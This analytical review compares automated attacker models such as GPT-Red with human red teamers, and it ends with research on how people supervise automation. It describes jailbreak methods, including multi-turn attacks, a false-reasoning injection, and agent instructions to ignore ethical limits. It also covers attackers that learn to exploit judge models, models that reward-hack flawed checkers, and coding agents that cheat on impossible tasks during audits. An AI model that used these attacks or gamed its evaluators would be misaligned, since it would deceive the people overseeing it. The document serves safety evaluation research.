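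That is good evidence that machines can use multi-turn attacks, but weaker evidence that they would have discovered them. People invented the method and then wrote programs to carry it out. Panfilov and colleagues point out that attacker models of this kind usually work from a prompt with examples that people selected.

### GPT-Red's weak spots

In July 2026, The Next Web reported that GPT-Red also did poorly when an attack needed a long conversation or had to be hidden in an image, and that people were still finding failures it had missed.

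The likely cause is that Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red less practice with long conversations and image attacks, though in some training settings it could converse with the target over several messages, and it could use an image generator to make attacks. They judged some of the resulting images highly realistic, but their main results don't include separate success rates for images or long conversations.

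Long conversations are also harder to learn from. The reward comes at the end, so it is hard to tell which of several messages led to it. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly, and an attacker choosing among ten approaches at each message has 100,000 of them after five messages. More training should help with both problems, but each practice attempt takes more computation than a single-message attack.

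In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also improved how its safeguards handle context from more than one conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate test for multi-turn jailbreaks.

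These gains could have come from a stronger attacker model, human red teaming or better defensive training. No later report seems to measure how well GPT-Red or a successor attacks over long conversations or through images. Good evidence supports the weakness as of July 2026, but whether it persists is uncertain. Since the weakness came at least partly from a lack of training on such attacks, it would be a poor reason to keep people on this work permanently.

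### What machines found first

Automated attackers also find inputs that people would almost never write. Panfilov and colleagues note that search programs discover unnatural but highly effective inputs that human red teamers often miss. Many of these programs use the target's internal workings to estimate which small changes to a string would make a harmful answer more likely. They keep the best changes and repeat, often ending with a string that means nothing to a reader.

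Nobody could search by hand for the meaningless strings used in these attacks. A string of 20 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^100 forms, and a person can't tell which string is closer to working. But people thought of this kind of attack and wrote the programs that found the individual strings.

The new class of attack found by GPT-Red's predecessors is a better example of machine discovery, because the idea itself came out of training. The attack imitates the target's reasoning, so the target treats a false conclusion as one it has already reached. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, compared it in The Next Web to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already verified it. According to Wallace and colleagues, these attacks tended to appear only late in training. The attacks worked on a wide range of models, and the attacker went on to find many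 variations.

The method was new to OpenAI's staff, which is strong evidence that automated attackers can do more than rework known methods. But outside researchers also discovered it, so it is not a method that only machines can find.

Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, noticed no wholly new strategy in the attacks from their 2025 search. A likely reason is that the search used an ordinary model that had not been trained as an attacker, and the number of queries was limited. GPT-Red's predecessors learned over long training runs against targets that kept blocking their old methods. The two teams may also have used different standards for what counts as a new strategy. One new class of attack is too few to estimate how often training will produce another.

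GPT-Red's records may contain more new methods that nobody has noticed. Someone has to read an attack, or at least sort it into a group, to recognise that it works in a new way, and a training run of this size produces far more attacks than OpenAI's staff could read.

### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

Training that rewards an attacker model only for success gives it no incentive to keep a method that works slightly less often than its best one. Suppose the model starts by using two methods equally, and they succeed on 50% and 40% of attempts. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies each method's share of the attacks by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The ratio of the better method's share to the other's grows by a factor of 1.25 each round, so the better method makes up 90% of attacks after ten rounds and 99% after 20.

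During training, the attacker has abandoned a method that still works four times in ten. That method may have exploited a different weakness in the target. If so, the developer would stop seeing attacks on that weakness, even though a real attacker could still exploit it. The developer could miss this because the attacker's success rate has risen from 45% to nearly 50%, so training appears to be going well.

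Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also push attackers toward a narrower range of attacks. Perez and colleagues' attacker came to use the same word in 78% of its questions, and Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their variety. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker was more likely to settle on a few strategies when trained against a target that wasn't learning than when trained against targets that adapted.

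An attacker model that receives no extra training can also repeat itself. Its original training data describes many published jailbreaks, so it tends to suggest those, and a search that builds on the highest-scoring attempts soon produces mostly variations on the first one that worked.

### Rewards and archives that add variety

Developers can counter this by paying the attacker for being different as well as for succeeding. In 2024, OpenAI introduced training methods meant to make attacks more varied while keeping them effective. A simple version of such a reward is

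reward = success rate + λ × (1 − share),

where *share* is the fraction of recent attacks that use the same method and λ sets how much variety is worth. In the example above, with λ at 0.2, the attacker would settle at 75% for the better method and 25% for the other. At that point both earn 0.55, so neither gains on the other. The average success rate falls from 50% to 47.5%, which is a small price for continuing to test a second weakness.

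In practice, it's hard to define "different". If the program compares wording, the attacker can get the bonus by paraphrasing one trick. If the program also gives the bonus for failed attacks, the attacker may produce many strange ones that don't work. Giving it only for successful attacks avoids that problem, but then a promising new method gets no reward until it succeeds.

Another way to protect a second-best method is to keep an archive of varied attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps a grid in which each cell combines a type of harm with a style of attack. A new attack competes only with the best one in its cell, so a mediocre attack in a rare style can survive alongside an excellent one in a common style. However, people choose the rows and columns, so the archive can fill every cell and still lack a style nobody thought to include.

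*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds new attack methods to its own library. One AI agent searches for papers on jailbreaking from the past year, scores them for novelty, and writes code for the promising methods. It also combines ideas from several papers into new proposals. It tests each method on a sample of harmful requests, reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time, and adds those that pass to the library. A second agent then chooses and combines methods from the library, using a record of what has worked before.

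The table shows the share of harmful requests broken on a standard benchmark.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer (growing library) | 82% | 69% | 28% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (learns new prompt designs) | 67% | 76% | 2% |
| Rainbow Teaming (grid archive) | 18% | 16% | 0% |
| Fixed template by Pliny the Prompter | 63% | 37% | 14% |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust of these targets, a fixed template by the well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Prompter beat every automated search that Zhou and colleagues tested except their own, AutoRedTeamer, which did twice as well as the template. This supports combining human discoveries with automated search. Rainbow Teaming's poor results suggest that a varied archive isn't enough to break a robust target. However, it used only four queries per request after building its archive, while AutoRedTeamer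 used 12 to 16 on these models.

Zhou and colleagues also report that AutoRedTeamer's test cases were as varied as those in human-written benchmarks, across 314 risk categories. That result concerns the range of harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the system discovered as many attack methods as people would. The system got new methods mainly from published research, much of it by people.

In 2026, OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red against many different targets, and the replay test on an early version suggests that this helped. Wallace and colleagues read the finished model's attacks and judged them very varied, even within a single scenario. Counting distinct methods over equal numbers of attempts would show whether the attacks differ in more than wording.

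### Estimating what both sides missed

If people and an attacker model search the same target separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many attacks both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose people find 40 failures, the model finds 200, and 20 are on both lists. The model found half of the failures that people found. If those 40 are a fair sample of everything there is to find, the model found about half of the total, so the total is about 400. In general,

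estimated total = (found by people × found by the model) / found by both.

Together the two sides have found 40 + 200 − 20 = 220 failures, so about 180 remain. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain because the overlap is only 20, and the usual approximation gives a range of roughly 280 to 500 for the total.

The calculation assumes that the model is no more likely to find a failure that people found than any other failure. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the target has 600 failures, and 200 of them involve a method that neither side would think of. Among the other 400, people find 10% and the model finds 50%, independently. The results are again 40, 200 and 20, so the estimate is again 400, which omits the 200 failures that neither side could find.

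For any mix of easy and hard failures, the estimate comes out at about

true total / (1 + Cov(*h*, *m*) / (E[*h*] · E[*m*])),

where *h* and *m* are the chances that people and the model find a given failure. When the same failures are hard for both, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. This is likely if attacker models learn their methods from published human attacks.

Specialisation has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Suppose a target has 300 weaknesses to single messages and 100 to long conversations. People find 30 of the first group and 40 of the second, while the model finds 180 and 10. If they search independently within each group, both find the same 18 in the first and the same 4 in the second. Combining the groups gives 70 found by people, 190 found by the model and 22 found by both, which produces an estimate of about 605 instead of the true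 400. Calculating each group separately gives the correct totals of 300 and 100. A developer should therefore separate long conversations, images and other types of attack before using the formula.

The two sides also need a common definition of a failure. If every difference in wording counts as a new failure, there will be almost no overlap, and the estimate will be very large. If all attacks that reach the same goal count as one failure, the overlap will be too large. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues analysed, people broke all 29 scenarios and the automated search broke 20, so the formula gives 29 × 20 / 20 = 29. This estimate leaves nothing more to find only because the organisers had fixed the number of scenarios at 29. Researchers could match failures by cause by training the target to resist one attack and checking whether it then resists the other.

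No published comparison seems to report the three numbers for methods of attack. Developers who use both people and attacker models could calculate them from their own records if neither side saw the other's findings first. OpenAI gives human attacks to GPT-Red to vary, which is useful for training but would create artificial overlap and make the estimate too low.

### Not yet found and out of reach

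When an automated attacker misses a method that people found, the cause may be temporary. The attack programs that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 could send only one message, so they missed multi-turn attacks. Most of the known differences between human and automated attackers have since narrowed in a similar way.

| Type of attack | Who found it first | Whether the other side can now use it |
|---|---|---|
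| Multi-turn conversation | People | Yes, although GPT-Red was weak at it in July 2026 |
| Change of tense | People | Yes, as part of some automated methods |
| Splitting a request into parts | People | Yes, including in multi-turn programs |
| Meaningless strings | Search programs that people designed | Only by running such a program |
| Imitating the target's reasoning | GPT-Red's predecessors and outside researchers, independently | Yes |

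An attacker model can in principle write any text that a person can type, so saying that it cannot find a text attack can only mean that it is extremely unlikely to do so with the access and computing power it has. If it tries a certain method about once in a million attempts, a large developer can run enough attempts for the method to appear. If it tries the method once in a trillion attempts, running enough of them is impractical.

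Feedback can shorten the search for an attack only if a partly developed attack scores higher than no attack at all. Some methods may fail completely until every part is in place, so rising scores can't guide a search toward them. A person might still find such a method by recalling a confidence trick or a misunderstanding at work. A single example can then enable an attacker model to use the method, and Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responded well to a few examples or general guidance.

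Human red teamers may also miss attacks that depend on expertise they lack. Li and colleagues also asked their red teamers, who had no technical background in biosecurity, to recover hazardous biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. They struggled so much that the researchers dropped the 30-minute limit. After 240 hours in total, the red teamers still beat the six programs combined by 25.6 percentage points, but Li and colleagues suspect that attackers would need specialist knowledge to do well.

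A fair test of machine discovery would use methods that people have found but not published. Li and colleagues released 537 conversations in which human attacks succeeded, so a newer attacker model that uses the same tactics may have learned them from that collection. A developer could instead keep a new human method secret, give an attacker model a target vulnerable to it, and see whether the model finds the method without a hint. If the model fails at first but succeeds with ten times the budget, the original budget was too small. If it still fails with a thousand times the budget but succeeds after seeing one example, the developer has good reason to keep paying people to look for new methods.

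## Harms nobody had specified, and who judges the results

An attacker model can be very inventive in pursuing a goal and still find no failures outside it. If a failure falls outside both the goal and the judge model's scoring rule, nothing directs the attacker to look for it, and the judge has no basis for flagging it if the attacker causes it by accident.

### How instructions change the results

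Researchers had rarely studied red teaming instructions themselves before Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including how precisely they name a risk, how long they are, whether they give examples or define harm, and how many attempts they allow. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may share almost none of these properties.

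In an experiment, they then took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study, and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm: loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. They specified each harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added a request about a particular poison as an example. This produced 45 sets of instructions.

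A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five open target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counted as a success. The table gives success rates per attempt, counting each refined attack as one attempt.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
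|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects. The same patterns appeared when a leading proprietary model replaced the attacker or the target. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may lead to attacks that the target recognises and refuses.

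The level of detail in the instructions had opposite effects for different types of harm, which the averages hide. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became narrower, but for psychological harm the narrowest instructions worked best. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with the broad instructions and about 5% with either narrower set. A developer who used only the narrower instructions would have thought the model much safer than it was.

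Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, so the people who design it largely decide what it covers. If an exercise finds few harms of some kind, the reason may be the instructions rather than the model. In their statistical analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

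The conclusion is convincing, but the experiment supports only part of it. The success rates measure how often attacks worked, not how many harms outside the instructions each exercise missed. The results for examples and definitions are also uncertain. Only two of the five original texts had examples and only two had definitions, so other differences among the texts could explain the gaps. The variables in the statistical analysis, including the choice of target, together explained only about a tenth of the variation in success.

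The attackers were also all models, although their instructions came from exercises for people. A person given a narrow brief might question it or stray from it, so the effects could be smaller or larger with human red teamers. Feffer and colleagues hope their simulations will lead to studies with people.

### Instructions for people and for agents

The review also compared instructions for people with instructions for AI agents. Instructions for people usually start with the aim of the exercise. They may suggest topics, and they often list forbidden actions, such as deleting data. People also get a brief about a field they have expertise in, such as medicine, more often than agents do. Instructions for agents usually assign a role, such as expert red teamer, and often tell the agent to ignore ethical limits so that it won't refuse. They also specify the format of inputs and outputs, because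 other programs have to read them.

For unexpected failures, the most important difference between human and automated red teaming is how the results are judged. People usually attack first and assess the results afterwards, and one person may do both. An automated agent usually either attacks or judges, and the attacker uses the judge's scores during the run to guide its next attempt. A response that is worrying but irrelevant to the goal gets a low score, so the attacker tries something else.

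Organisers can restrict people in much the same way. According to CSET, the 2024 DEF CON contest defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation. Contestants therefore had little reason to report a harm that the documentation didn't cover.

### What people noticed without being asked

Red teamers found GPT-4o imitating users' voices without being asked to, behaviour that Ahmad and colleagues describe as unintentional. An attacker model with a list of harmful requests would probably have missed it, since no harmful request was needed. A judge model that read only transcripts would have missed it too, because the words could be ordinary.

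Red teamers also discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text. This was an ability rather than a harmful response, but it seemed worth measuring once someone had noticed it. OpenAI then began testing whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another model to read. With DALL-E 3, open-ended testing revealed gaps in how the system handled misleading images and images of self-harm.

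OpenAI gives people open-ended instructions when it wants them to explore new risks. Microsoft's red team also works on harms that nobody has defined yet. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* explains that benchmarks can't explore such harms because they measure only existing ideas of harm. For example, when language models seemed to be getting more persuasive, the team began to consider how someone could misuse that ability.

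These cases show that people find failures they weren't asked to look for, but we can't tell how often. OpenAI chose its examples to illustrate the value of red teaming. It doesn't report how many hours of testing produced nothing new, or what an attacker model found in the same versions of these systems.

A developer can lose the benefit of such discoveries if its procedures don't cover them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia's framework 10% for how it used red teaming findings, because the framework considered only risks the company had specified in advance. The review recommends open-ended red teaming and a new analysis of related risks whenever someone finds an unforeseen one.

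### Harms that depend on language and place

A model may refuse a harmful request in English and comply with it in another language. Automated testing suits this problem well because a program can send requests in many languages and compare the answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) collected about 315 responses from an older Llama model in each of ten languages. One judge model rated 9 English and 129 Swahili responses unsafe, and a second rated 8 and 133 unsafe. The gap is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain because the first judge also marked 94 Swahili responses as invalid.

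Judge models can also apply a written policy well in some languages other than English. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge's verdicts of safe or unsafe agreed closely with those of native speakers, scoring 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This may not hold everywhere, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judge models' consistency varied with the language, the safety criterion and the kind of harm.

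In *IndicSafeEval*, the native speakers worked from the same safety policy as the judge, so even perfect agreement between them would not show which harms the policy had left out. Nobody asked the speakers that question. A policy written elsewhere would probably omit the Korean prejudice against graduates of regional universities, for example. Once someone has described this prejudice, an attacker model can test for it thousands of times. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model would test for such a harm without first being given a description of it.

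### Letting a model choose what to test

Many automated systems now write their own tests, but from a list of risks that people supply. Zhou and colleagues gave AutoRedTeamer its risk categories, and its tests succeeded against one Llama model 90% of the time, compared with 21% for tests that people had written. This is a big improvement within those categories, but the system added no new ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories an attacker has triggered, so an attacker could get a perfect score and still miss threats outside those six.

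Writing the scoring rule is easier to automate than choosing the goal. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a language model writes a separate set of scoring criteria for each goal. Developers can therefore test for a new harm without first building a way to measure it, but someone still has to name the harm.

Open-ended auditing gives the attacker model more freedom. In Petri, a leading auditing tool, an auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates any software that the target model tries to use. A judge model then scores the whole exchange. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Petri comes with 173 sets of starting instructions and scores the target on 38 traits. Some traits are harmless, such as how funny the target is, so an audit can pick up much more than an ordinary jailbreak test.

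Even so, Petri's standard settings can miss behaviour that nobody anticipated. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used Petri on models with hidden biases towards particular things. The standard version detected too few of these biases, because its instructions didn't tell the auditor to look for odd preferences and its judge didn't score them. The researchers had to replace both the instructions and the judge.

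The results also depend on what the auditor reads beforehand. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to see whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. They ran about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and reading material, and a panel of judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. For one auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark.

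Most of the increase remained when the auditor received the benchmark's abstract but no records. A good description of the failure seems to have helped more than knowledge of the target. In another combination, giving the auditor real software as inspiration lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours tested.

A low score may mean only that the audit was poor. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk when Petri tested it and 82.1 when ANCHOR's auditor did. ANCHOR uses a specially trained auditor and lets the target take real actions instead of simulated ones. Its developers had an interest in showing a large gap, but even a much smaller one would make a single audit a poor basis for calling a model safe.

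Two other projects come closer to testing whether an audit could find something new. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an auditor tried to reproduce the behaviour behind each of four steps in a real incident. It received a short description of each behaviour but little or nothing about the circumstances. Some steps took far more trials than others, which suggests that audits with more computing power can elicit a wider range of behaviour. But the researchers could write those descriptions only because the incident had already happened.

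In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers plant an unusual behaviour in a model and ask an auditing agent to work out what it is. The agent's instructions can tell it that there is something to find, whereas developers testing a new model don't know whether there is. A harder test would include some models with nothing planted, so that an auditor would lose points for reporting a problem that isn't there.

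So far, models have proved good at exploring a behaviour that someone has described, but there is still little evidence that they can come up with the description themselves.

### How well judge models agree with people

Judge models can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judge models and people gave the same score on a five-point scale to 87% of final responses, while pairs of people did so for 84%. The sample was only 80 examples.

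Other tests show larger errors. *ATTCK-R* (2026) checked three judge models on 300 conversations. The best one wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless conversations and missed about 15% of harmful ones. In *MultiBreak* (2026), attack success rates for the same target models differed by about 30% depending on which of two judges was used.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks. The judges did only slightly better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

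Much of the difference arises because people labeled only responses that another judge model had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the responses that the other model had wrongly flagged. The four judges would score much better over a complete run, but the study is a good guide to what a supervisor finds among flagged responses. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%.

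Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. False alarms also inflate the success rates of attackers that make many attempts, since the judge may wrongly count any one of those attempts as a success. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

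People are also an imperfect standard, as the disagreements in Anthropic's 2022 exercise showed. Agreement on whether a response was harmful was higher in *ATTCK-R*, at 0.73, and the team discussed each remaining disagreement and settled on one label. A single label makes it possible to score a judge model, but it removes the minority view. With insults and stereotypes, the person in the minority may be the only one who belongs to the targeted group.

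### Attackers that learn to please the judge

Attackers trained with reinforcement learning can exploit a judge's mistakes. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge. The study used a different judge for the final test and had people check the scores. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for the same reason.

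Experiments outside red teaming show how badly such training can go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a checker made this kind of mistake only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

A model also has to come across a judge's mistake by chance before it can learn to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge that accepted any answer to a maths problem if it lacked the usual box. One model began to exploit this after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. Another left out the box only 5 times in 76,800 answers and never learned to exploit the mistake.

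Reinforcement learning can also reward attacker models for exploiting a judge's mistakes. The most dangerous mistakes are the ones a judge makes consistently and an attacker is likely to find early. Switching between judges during training might help, because a trick that works on one would often fail on the next, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that all the judges share.

### What a supervisor never sees

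Suppose an attacker model makes 10,000 attacks, of which 100 cause real failures. The judge model catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 responses. It therefore flags 90 + 198 = 288 responses, of which fewer than a third are real failures. The reported success rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

A supervisor who reads all 288 flagged responses can throw out the false alarms but never sees the other 10 failures, which are among the 9,712 unflagged responses. Reading 1,000 of those at random would give a 66% chance of finding at least one failure. A 95% chance would require reading about 2,500, and a supervisor who trusts the flags is unlikely to read any. The 10 may also have something in common. If the judge consistently misses one kind of failure, the developer could conclude that the target model doesn't fail in that way.

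This judge is better than many real ones. With the error rates from *ATTCK-R*, it would flag 1,273 responses, of which only 85 would be real failures, and it would miss another 15 real failures.

Suppose that 50 of the 9,900 supposedly harmless responses contain a harm that the judge's rule doesn't cover. If the judge flags them at the same rate as the rest, it will flag about one of the 50, and a supervisor applying the same rule will probably dismiss that one as a false alarm. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because one that followed the rule perfectly would flag none of them. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses would include about five, enough for an attentive reader to notice a pattern and report it, if readers are allowed to report harms the rule leaves out.

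## What happens to people who supervise automation

People who sample unflagged responses can catch what a judge model misses, but only if they stay attentive to a machine that seldom seems to fail. Pilots, plant operators and doctors have had jobs like this for much longer than red teamers, and research on them points to three separate effects. People may stop checking a machine that is usually right. They may lose track of what the machine is doing and why. They may also become worse at the task because the machine now does it, which researchers call deskilling. The term does not cover supervisors who never learned the task.

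Distraction, not following events, and lack of skill are easy to confuse because in each case the machine fails and the person responds late or not at all. But recovery times differ greatly. A distracted expert can recover as soon as somebody points to the fault, while an expert who hasn't followed events may need some minutes to catch up. Someone without the skill needs training.

### Bainbridge's ironies

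In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a task can make the human part of it harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to design the person out, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

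Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After only watching for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than normal.

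Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also learn how an industrial plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills.

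Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

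Bainbridge saw a more serious problem when a company installs a machine because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. She called this task impossible, because the person can't follow all the decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Supervising automation can also be an unpleasant job, both boring and with a lot of responsibility. At one plant, managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual control.

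The final irony is that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they so rarely give anyone a chance to practise. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turn a similar idea into an economic model. An organisation has an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors themselves. Let *m* be the chance of missing an error while the checker works, *K* the skill of the staff and *G* the precision of the checker. The main condition is

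∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0.

When the checker is better, extra staff skill prevents fewer missed errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first fails, the staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with the worse checker.

Those numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of any real workplace. Bainbridge's paper also contains no new experiment, although it draws on many earlier ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI agents. It describes approval fatigue, in which users who get repeated permission requests stop reading what they approve. It too is a position paper, so the strength of the argument depends on how well experiments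 and workplace studies support it.

### Attention: rare failures and trusted machines

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a machine to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this low-prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images somewhat like baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

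Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to report a target when they expect few. In a standard model of detection, each image gives the searcher an impression of strength *x*. Its values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 if there is no target and on *d* if there is one. A searcher who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a target when

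*x* > *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*,

where *p* is the share of images with a target. With *d* at 3 and *p* at 50%, the searcher misses 6.7% of targets, close to the 7% in the experiment. With *p* at 1%, the threshold doubles and the searcher misses 51%.

So missing many rare targets can minimise total errors, because it avoids many false alarms. It's a bad policy if a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in baggage screening or safety testing. The volunteers also tended to give up sooner when targets were rare, which the formula leaves out.

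Because the researchers controlled how often targets appeared, the experiment is strong evidence that rarity causes misses in visual search. The size of the effect for someone reading text is less certain. In the earlier example of 10,000 attacks, only about one unflagged response in a thousand was a real failure, which is rarer than anything the volunteers faced.

A machine's reliability gives people another reason to watch it less carefully. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did several flight tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch did not have this difficulty.

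Automation bias is relying on a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the machine gives no warning and the person misses a problem that other instruments show. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether 25 professional pilots in a simulator would miss automation failures or act on false alerts. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that their other instruments would have revealed. When the system falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot who responded to the message eventually shut down the engine, although the other indicators were normal. The pilots' experience didn't protect them from these errors, but the study had no group flying without automation, so it can't show how many of the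 errors the automation caused.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had some students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid and others without one. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

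This is the best evidence that an aid can make people miss things they would otherwise catch, since the two groups differed mainly in whether they had the aid. But the students were beginners with little at stake. The pilots had far more experience and still made both kinds of error, which makes the result harder to attribute to inexperience.

Parasuraman and Manzey brought these findings together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had treated complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a trusted machine, as separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both arise largely from how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, so a person who stops checking a reliable machine is often attending to something that seems more urgent. Gan and Gan, citing the review, note that experts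 made both omission and commission errors, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented them.

A little evidence suggests that users of generative AI behave the same way. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers who described 936 occasions when they had used it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This fits the older experiments but is much weaker evidence, because the workers were describing their own thinking and may have trusted the AI more on easier tasks.

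### Awareness: taking over from outside the loop

People who have been monitoring a task respond more slowly or less well when they have to take it over than people who have been doing it. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Even alert and skilled people can take over badly, because they don't know what has been going on.

Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives rule-based advice. Participants worked at one of five levels of automation, from choosing every route themselves to watching the program choose. The program then failed, and they had to decide alone.

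After the failure, people who had been out of the loop took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness, meaning they perceived and understood less of what was happening. Under full automation, they could still report the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working out an answer to passively receiving one. Participants who kept more control over the decisions were less affected.

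The session was too short for participants to lose a skill, so the experiment separates effects on awareness from long-term deskilling fairly well. It shows that the problem can appear within a single session, but provides little evidence about how experienced workers cope.

Later researchers compared systems by their degree of automation (DOA), which rises as a machine does more of a task or makes more of the decisions. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation helps while the system works but hurts when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

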